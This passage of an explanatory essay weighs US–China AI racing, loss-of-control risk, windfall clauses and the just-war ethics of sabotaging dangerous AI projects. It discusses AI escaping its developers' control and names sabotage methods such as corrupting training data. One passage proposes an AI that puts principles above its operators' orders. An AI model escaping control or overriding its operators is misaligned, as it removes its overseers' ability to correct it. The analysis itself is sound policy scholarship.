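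Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to bring dominance should be especially worried about losing control of it. An AI that could overpower every other country's forces would probably have to improve so fast that methods of control couldn't keep up. If it escaped, the country that built it couldn't defend itself either.

Racers reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, and that a lead gives them time for this research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that better models can help, but if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation. Agreements to prevent war and laws to prevent misuse also take time, and better AI does little to speed them up. A lead helps only if the leader is willing to give up some of it for safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would. This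 criticism applies to only one government, and another might use its lead more carefully.

### What if the rival won't stop?

Katzke and Futerman give an example that favours racing. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10% risk of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. An agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese project to below 10% would reverse the decision, even if inspectors could miss some cheating.

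The result also depends on treating Chinese dominance as equally bad as extinction. If a Chinese project had the same 10% risk of losing control, the United States should hold back unless it considers Chinese dominance at least about 44% as bad as extinction. The physicist Arthur Compton took an extreme view when he discussed the chance that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere. He said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Aschenbrenner could answer that people might eventually have overthrown the Nazis, but might never overthrow a dictator with superintelligence.

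Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing through a series of changes to a country's payoffs. They use the numbers only to rank the outcomes.

| Step in the argument | Neither races | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Add the catastrophic risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubt that being first brings dominance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
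| Add the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Adding catastrophic risks to the game leaves it a prisoner's dilemma, because a country still does better by racing alone than by joint restraint. The game becomes a stag hunt only after they also lower the value of racing alone and raise the value of cooperation. Someone who accepts all their warnings about catastrophe but still expects the winner to dominate could therefore reject their conclusion. However, they apply the catastrophic risks only when both countries race, and a lone racer could cause a catastrophe too.

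Even in the last row, a country does better to race if its rival is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case, partly because extinction might be far worse than losing. They think the case is unrealistic because no rival is certain to race whatever others do, and a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

Aschenbrenner doubts that an agreement would last, because even a little cheating might be decisive if a few months' lead in AI could bring dominance. The United States and the Soviet Union could reduce their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so a little cheating made little difference. Katzke and Futerman reply, much like the defenders of MAIM, that other countries could easily observe the huge data centres needed for advanced AI. They admit that cheating may become harder to detect if better algorithms reduce the computing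 power required, so their reply is strongest for an agreement made soon.

### What would make a victory legitimate?

Winning the race safely could still be unjust. A company that gets ahead lawfully and without endangering others needs no special permission to keep its lead, but dominance needs much more justification because the people under it could no longer refuse, compete or leave.

Katzke and Futerman argue that American dominance could destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect. The few officials or executives who controlled a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as the country had over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier. Aschenbrenner defends democracy by arguing that free societies deserve trust because they can correct their mistakes. That argument also counts against dominance, because it implies that nobody should hold power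 that others can't correct.

Limits on the winner's power would have to be in place before the race is won, since nobody could impose them afterwards. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the AI would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' orders, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal command. They doubt that anyone could work out how to build such an AI during a secret race.

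The consent of the people affected is even harder to get. American voters could consent only for themselves, and if China accepted a deal because it had already lost, that would be closer to surrender than consent. Racers can fairly reply that waiting for the whole world to agree would give autocrats a veto, and that a victorious autocrat wouldn't seek anyone's consent. This is a strong reason to prevent an autocrat's dominance, but it justifies a democracy's dominance only if nothing less would prevent the autocrat's.

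In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) name two conditions for humanity to benefit from AI. People must keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and a global security system must keep relations between rivals stable enough to make that possible. A balance of power could meet both conditions without anyone winning the race.

### Promising to share the prize

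A winner could at least share its gains. Under a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies promise in advance to donate a large part of any extremely high profits to good causes. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack add this promise to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues and find that it can also make the race safer.

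In the earlier example, Alder leads Birch by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, so each company values a rival's safe victory at half its own. Alder can then choose a safety level of only 0.4.

Now both companies promise to donate half the prize, and each values donated money 80% as much as money it keeps. Winning is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.9. Losing is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.65. Birch has less to gain by overtaking, so Alder can raise its safety to 0.72 and stay ahead.

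| Share of prize pledged | Value of winning | Value of losing | Alder's safety | Alder's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 66% | 0.87 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.87 |

Alder more than doubles its expected payoff by pledging about two-thirds of the prize, because it no longer risks a disaster. Companies gain more from such a pledge when the race is more dangerous. In Bova and colleagues' main example, two companies that don't yet know who is ahead would both gain by pledging the whole prize, as long as they value donated money at least about 60% as much as money they keep.

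However, the clause works only if every competitor signs and the winner pays. Bova and colleagues find that companies would rarely want to leave the agreement during the race. The temptation is greater after the race, when the winner has the money and no longer needs its rivals to be cautious. They note that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. The clause is therefore most believable when the prize is money and a court can still collect it. The clause also gives outsiders no say over the risks, although they share the benefits.

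### Can talk of a race start one?

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, distinguish the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking about one. They warn of corner-cutting and conflict, and look for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation instead. In one of the earlier stag hunts, Alder held back only if it was more than 55% sure that Birch would too. Even a false claim that Birch is racing could push Alder's confidence below 55%. Alder would then race, and Birch might start racing in response, which would make the claim true.

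Rendall and colleagues think this could happen between the United States and China. They don't see the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, or clear public signs that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote ÓhÉigeartaigh's later conclusion that the story of such a Chinese effort is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), many of the people promoting this story benefit from it through investments or looser regulation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that OpenAI, for example, has argued that some copyright rules would hurt the United States in its race with China.

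People who profit from a warning can still be right, and China could be working on superintelligence quietly. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh accepted in 2018 that talk of a race reflected real changes, including China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI. Such talk also came from outside the United States. In 2017, Russian President Vladimir Putin predicted that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world". *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security, opens with that prediction, then argues that the idea of an AI arms race misjudges the risks and adds new ones.

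Rendall and colleagues recommend that countries share better ways to control AI with their rivals, which would help even if a rival refused to stop. A country would be in danger too if its rival lost control of an AI. For the same reason, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union during the Cold War about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authority. Countries would have to be more careful about sharing methods that also make AI more capable, because those could help a rival go faster.

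## Can sabotaging a dangerous AI project be justified?

Sharing ways to control AI won't help if a rival ignores them and continues a dangerous project. If that project might kill people all over the world who never agreed to the risk, those people seem entitled to defend themselves, and their governments seem entitled to defend them.

Philosophers discuss this in terms of liability. A person is liable to defensive force if, because of what they have done, using force against them doesn't wrong them, even if they meant no harm. Jeff McMahan argues that a careful driver whose car suddenly goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian is liable, because he chose to drive and knew that cars can endanger others. An AI developer that believes its system might escape control has knowingly taken a far bigger risk with other people's lives. It can't easily appeal to the benefits either. *Confronting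 Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even medical research or national defence could never justify AI development that led to human extinction.

Liability means only that the developer couldn't complain if someone stopped it. It doesn't settle who may do so, when, or at what cost to other people. The theory of just war has tests for those questions, and three invented cases show how they apply to AI:

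- Alder secretly corrupts Birch's training data. Its executives talk about safety, but they want to protect their market share.
- A state, Norland, secretly disables an AI project in another state, Westmark. It sincerely believes that the project has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe.
- A treaty body disables a data centre in a member state after inspectors prove that the state is training a forbidden model there.

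### Just cause and imminence

A just cause is a wrong serious enough to justify force. Alder has no just cause, because Birch does not wrong it by winning customers. Norland's fear is more serious, but in *Just and Unjust Wars* the political philosopher Michael Walzer rejects preventive war, which is an attack meant to prevent a danger that is still distant. Such a war kills soldiers who may not have threatened anyone.

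Walzer allows a state to strike first against a "sufficient threat", which has three parts: a clear intent to injure, active preparation that makes the intent dangerous, and a situation in which waiting would greatly increase the risk. His example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. Egypt had massed troops on the border and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and President Nasser had said that Egypt's goal in any war would be to destroy Israel. Walzer thinks Egypt probably didn't plan to attack first, but that Israel would have been open to attack at any time if it had accepted the troop build-up and the closure.

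Westmark's project involves active preparation, but if its engineers have only misjudged the risk, they don't intend to injure anyone. Norland then has to rely on McMahan's kind of liability instead of Walzer's test. A bid for world domination fits Walzer's test better. Researchers at RAND have called threats to sabotage AI projects "unilateral and coercive", and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these words describe the pursuit of dominance, while the threats are self-defence. Norland should say which danger it fears, because evidence of a plan to dominate would come from Westmark's orders and strategy papers, while evidence of recklessness would come from its laboratories.

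The treaty body can also argue that a project has broken an agreed limit. For Walzer, an arms build-up isn't a threat in itself "unless it violates some formally or tacitly agreed-upon limit". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The draft would also ban groups of more than 16 top AI chips outside monitored sites. Sixteen such chips together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

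However, proving that a state broke the limit doesn't prove that its AI is dangerous. Scher and his co-authors estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as their limit allows. A state that repeated that run would break the limit, yet people have used DeepSeek-R1 since January 2025 without a catastrophe. Scher and his co-authors defend a low limit because nobody knows how much training is dangerous, and because better algorithms let a run of the same size produce a more capable model. These are good reasons to inspect and stop such a run, but weak reasons to bomb the site.

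The imminence test requires that the danger be about to strike. In its strictest form, which goes back to the American statesman Daniel Webster, the threat must leave no time for deliberation. That standard suits an army at the border better than a training run, which may look harmless for months and then be impossible to stop. Vergara's *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention* argues that pre-emption differs from prevention in the certainty of an unjust violation of rights, not in how soon it will happen. This would remove Norland's problem with timing but create a bigger one, because 30% is far from certain. A more forgiving version would require that the last chance to stop the project be about to pass. Norland could meet that standard only if it knew roughly when that would happen.

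### Necessity

Force is necessary only if nothing milder would work. Alder can complain to a regulator, sue or build a better product. Norland could ask Westmark's government for safety rules, offer to share its own methods, propose inspections or impose sanctions. The coalition that Scher and colleagues propose would use sanctions and visa bans to press states that break the rules, and would disrupt a project only if needed.

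The target can also make force unnecessary. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could lower the risk of preventive war by showing rivals that it wouldn't use advanced AI to dominate them. The paper doesn't claim that this is the best approach, but it argues that even a modest rise in rivals' confidence might keep them from attacking. If Westmark offered credible evidence of such restraint, Norland could no longer cite fear of domination as a reason to attack. It could still fear an accident, because Westmark might fail to control its AI despite good intentions.

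Walzer says that states should prefer measures short of war whenever they would be nearly as effective. He adds that hostile acts short of war can be "an essay in restraint", a sign that a state wants to limit a quarrel. He later called for a separate theory of such force. Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun developed one and added a test of how likely the act is to escalate into war. Disabling Westmark's software is therefore easier to justify than bombing its data centre, unless Westmark is likely to mistake the intrusion for the start of an invasion.

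### Proportionality and chance of success

Proportionality compares the harm that force prevents with the harm it does. Chance of success is the likelihood that force would prevent any harm. Both depend on how much an attack lowers the danger, not on how large the danger is.

Suppose Norland is right that the risk of catastrophe is 30%. Its attack has a 60% chance of working, and the resulting delay would give researchers time to reduce the risk to 25%. On average, the attack lowers the risk by 0.6 × 5, or three percentage points. Suppose it also brings a 10% chance of a war a quarter as bad as the catastrophe, which is equivalent to 2.5 points of catastrophe risk. The attack then does slightly more good than harm. But if the real risk is 10% and the delay would reduce it by the same proportion, the attack lowers it by only one point and does more harm than good.

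Past sabotage gives little reason to assume a better result. MIRI's essay notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. A developer can also restart training from the last undamaged copy of its model. The essay describes two tabletop exercises in which players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. It reports that even unrestricted attacks have not yet halted development in these exercises, but acknowledges that the sample is limited. Barnett and Scher cite American cyber sabotage of North Korea's nuclear programme as a precedent, but North Korea now has dozens of nuclear weapons.

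Alder is even less likely to make the world safer. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that if one AI company collapsed, others would buy the chips it no longer needed. He thinks superintelligence would very probably kill everyone, but he rejects attacks by individuals because stopping 5% of AI research would only delay the disaster slightly. By his reasoning, even someone certain of the danger would not be justified in private violence. A treaty body that tracks the world's AI chips has a better chance of making the world safer because it can also keep the violator from buying replacements.

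Sabotage can also harm people who aren't liable for anything, and that harm counts against it. A data centre that trains a dangerous model may also hold hospital records, and sabotaging it could cut doctors off from them in the middle of an operation. Another of Barnett and Scher's precedents is the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear research. In 1944 Norwegian saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water for it, killing 14 of their compatriots. Historians later learned that Germany had been far from building a bomb.

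Secret tampering leaves the building intact, but its effects are hard to contain. If Norland corrupts Westmark's data and nobody notices, a hospital could use the faulty model. In the early 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union obtain tampered software that eventually led to a pipeline disaster, according to the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, though some historians doubt that story. Norland should prefer a method it can reverse, such as locking the training files, and it should warn any hospital that would lose service.

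### Who has the authority?

A company has no authority to use force on the public's behalf. Alder's executives answer to its owners, and nobody outside the company can vote them out.

States have more authority, but the United Nations Charter forbids them to use or threaten force against one another. The exceptions are consent, Security Council authorisation and self-defence against an armed attack that has begun or is imminent. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, the law professors who wrote the Lieber Institute article, conclude that China's AI development is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent attack on the United States, and that poisoning training data would probably not count as force. It might still be an unlawful intervention if it coerced China in matters that a state may decide for itself, but they think a carefully designed operation could avoid that.

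Their reading has the odd result that a public threat to bomb a data centre would break the Charter, while secretly corrupting its data might be lawful. The secret act is morally worse in one respect, because the target gets no warning and no chance to comply.

The philosopher John Lango observes that discussions of the ethics of war usually take the standpoint of a single state. He cites the 2002 American security strategy, in which the government said it would "not hesitate to act alone". A treaty body has a better claim to judge than a single state because its members agreed to the rules in advance. If they also agreed to let it disable forbidden projects, it could argue that the Charter's exception for consent applies.

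But it matters who runs the treaty body. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement, and they could admit others. Scher and colleagues defend this as reflecting which states hold power. A smaller state might reasonably ask who would disable an American or Chinese project, and a state that never joined hasn't consented to the agreement.

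### Where the three cases part

| Test | Alder | Norland | Treaty body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just cause | No | Yes, if the 30% is well founded | Yes, if the breach is dangerous |
| Imminence | No | Only if the last chance is passing | Likely, if training is under way |
| Necessity | No | Only after milder steps fail | Yes, if the violator refuses to stop |
| Proportionality | No | Depends on the risk of war | Likely, if the action is narrow |
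| Chance of success | Poor | Uncertain | Better, if it controls the chip supply |
| Authority | None | Weak | Strong over members only |

Alder's sabotage would be wrong even if Birch's model were dangerous, because Alder could take its evidence to a government. It would be justified only in an emergency, such as if Birch's AI agents were already attacking hospitals and Alder could stop them before anyone else could act.

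Norland shouldn't act on its own 30% estimate. Its case would be much stronger if independent experts confirmed that figure, Westmark had refused inspections, and Norland could disable the project without killing anyone. The treaty body's case would fail if the training run were small and harmless, or if the only proof came from the violator's main rival.

States can find it hard to agree on what would count as proof. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in early 1963, the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviets offered three. They settled for a treaty that left underground tests legal.

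### Can a saboteur judge its own case?

Norland's sincerity doesn't make its estimate reliable. According to Scher and colleagues, many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, and Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. Norland's figure for one project is higher than both figures for AI as a whole. The project might be unusually dangerous, but Norland should find out why others disagree. If four equally well-informed governments put the risk at 5%, the average of their estimates and Norland's is 10%, and at that risk the calculation above would not justify the attack.

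Norland also stands to gain. *Against racing to AGI* explains that a country that wants to win the race has a reason to slow its competitors, whatever it thinks about safety. Suppose Norland's own project has a 25% risk of catastrophe, compared with 30% for Westmark's, each country is equally likely to finish first, and only the first AI can cause a catastrophe. Destroying Westmark's project would lower the total risk from 27.5% to 25%. Norland would tell the world that it had removed a 30% danger, but it would have lowered the total risk by only 2.5 points and won the race. An offer to stop its own project under inspection would be much better evidence that it was acting for everyone's safety.

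Secrecy makes these problems worse. In a debate about American covert action, the former CIA director William Colby (1989) argued that such action must be proportionate self-defence. Beitz (1989), in *Covert Intervention as a Moral Problem*, thinks Colby defines self-defence so broadly that this requirement would do little to prevent abuse. He worries that covert operations manipulate people, sometimes hide who is responsible, and escape democratic control. All three concerns apply to Norland. Westmark's engineers would make decisions based on false results, Westmark might blame another country, and Norland's voters couldn't object to an attack they didn't know about.

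Treverton (1989), in *Imposing a Standard*, suggests asking whether a covert action could survive exposure halfway through, whether it contradicts the government's public policy, what signal it would send and to whom, and what the government would do if it failed. Norland would have trouble with the last question, because if quiet tampering failed, it would have to live with the danger or try something more violent, and its rival would now be on guard.

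Any permission that Norland claims also belongs to other states. If a state may attack a project whenever it sincerely believes that the risk of catastrophe is at least 10%, any government could attack an American developer and quote Amodei in its defence. The risk of a mistaken attack also grows with the number of states that may decide for themselves. If ten states each had an independent 5% chance per year of wrongly deciding that a harmless project was too dangerous to tolerate, there would be a 40% chance each year that at least one of them did. This is the best reason to reserve the decision for a body that needs several states to agree, even though it might act too late against a dangerous project.

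### Threatening sabotage without wanting to carry it out

Hendrycks and his co-authors present MAIM as a description of a deterrent that already exists between states, not as a call for attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that its proposals would replace "unstructured preemption" with something more stable. But they also write that disruption "would clearly be warranted" if a rival state had a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation with full autonomy. Because they endorse disruption in that case, they have to defend carrying out an attack as well as threatening one.

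In Walzer's view of nuclear weapons, a threat can be right even if the attack would be wrong. Hendrickson's *In Defense of Realism* recalls that Walzer reluctantly accepted nuclear deterrence, although it relied on a threat to kill millions of civilians. He reasoned that states made the threat so that they would never have to carry it out, and that the threat seemed defensible compared with the horror of the act. This argument is weaker for MAIM because disabling a data centre is far less terrible than destroying a city. Leaders are therefore more likely to do it, and they can't defend the threat by saying that nobody would ever carry it out.

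The better defence of a threat is that the target can avoid the harm. Yudkowsky wants the force used to uphold a treaty to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", like a well-run state's use of force against lawbreakers. His example is North Korea building an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips. The United States and China would say plainly that they were terrified and would destroy it with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He accepts the risk of nuclear retaliation, though he thinks it unlikely. He insists on a blunt warning because wars have started when governments misread polite ones.

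A threat against an AI project is fair only if the target knows what it must stop doing, can prove that it has stopped, and will then be left alone. Such threats don't yet meet these conditions, because no agreed limit exists and outsiders can't easily verify what a developer is training. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless.

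*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a report that calls on the United States to start preparing drills in response to China's AI development. Drills could make a threat more believable, but unless the United States also stated what limit on AI development it was enforcing, China would not know how to avoid an attack. If China ignored the threat, the United States would still have to decide whether an attack was justified, because its wish to keep its word would not make the attack more necessary or less deadly.
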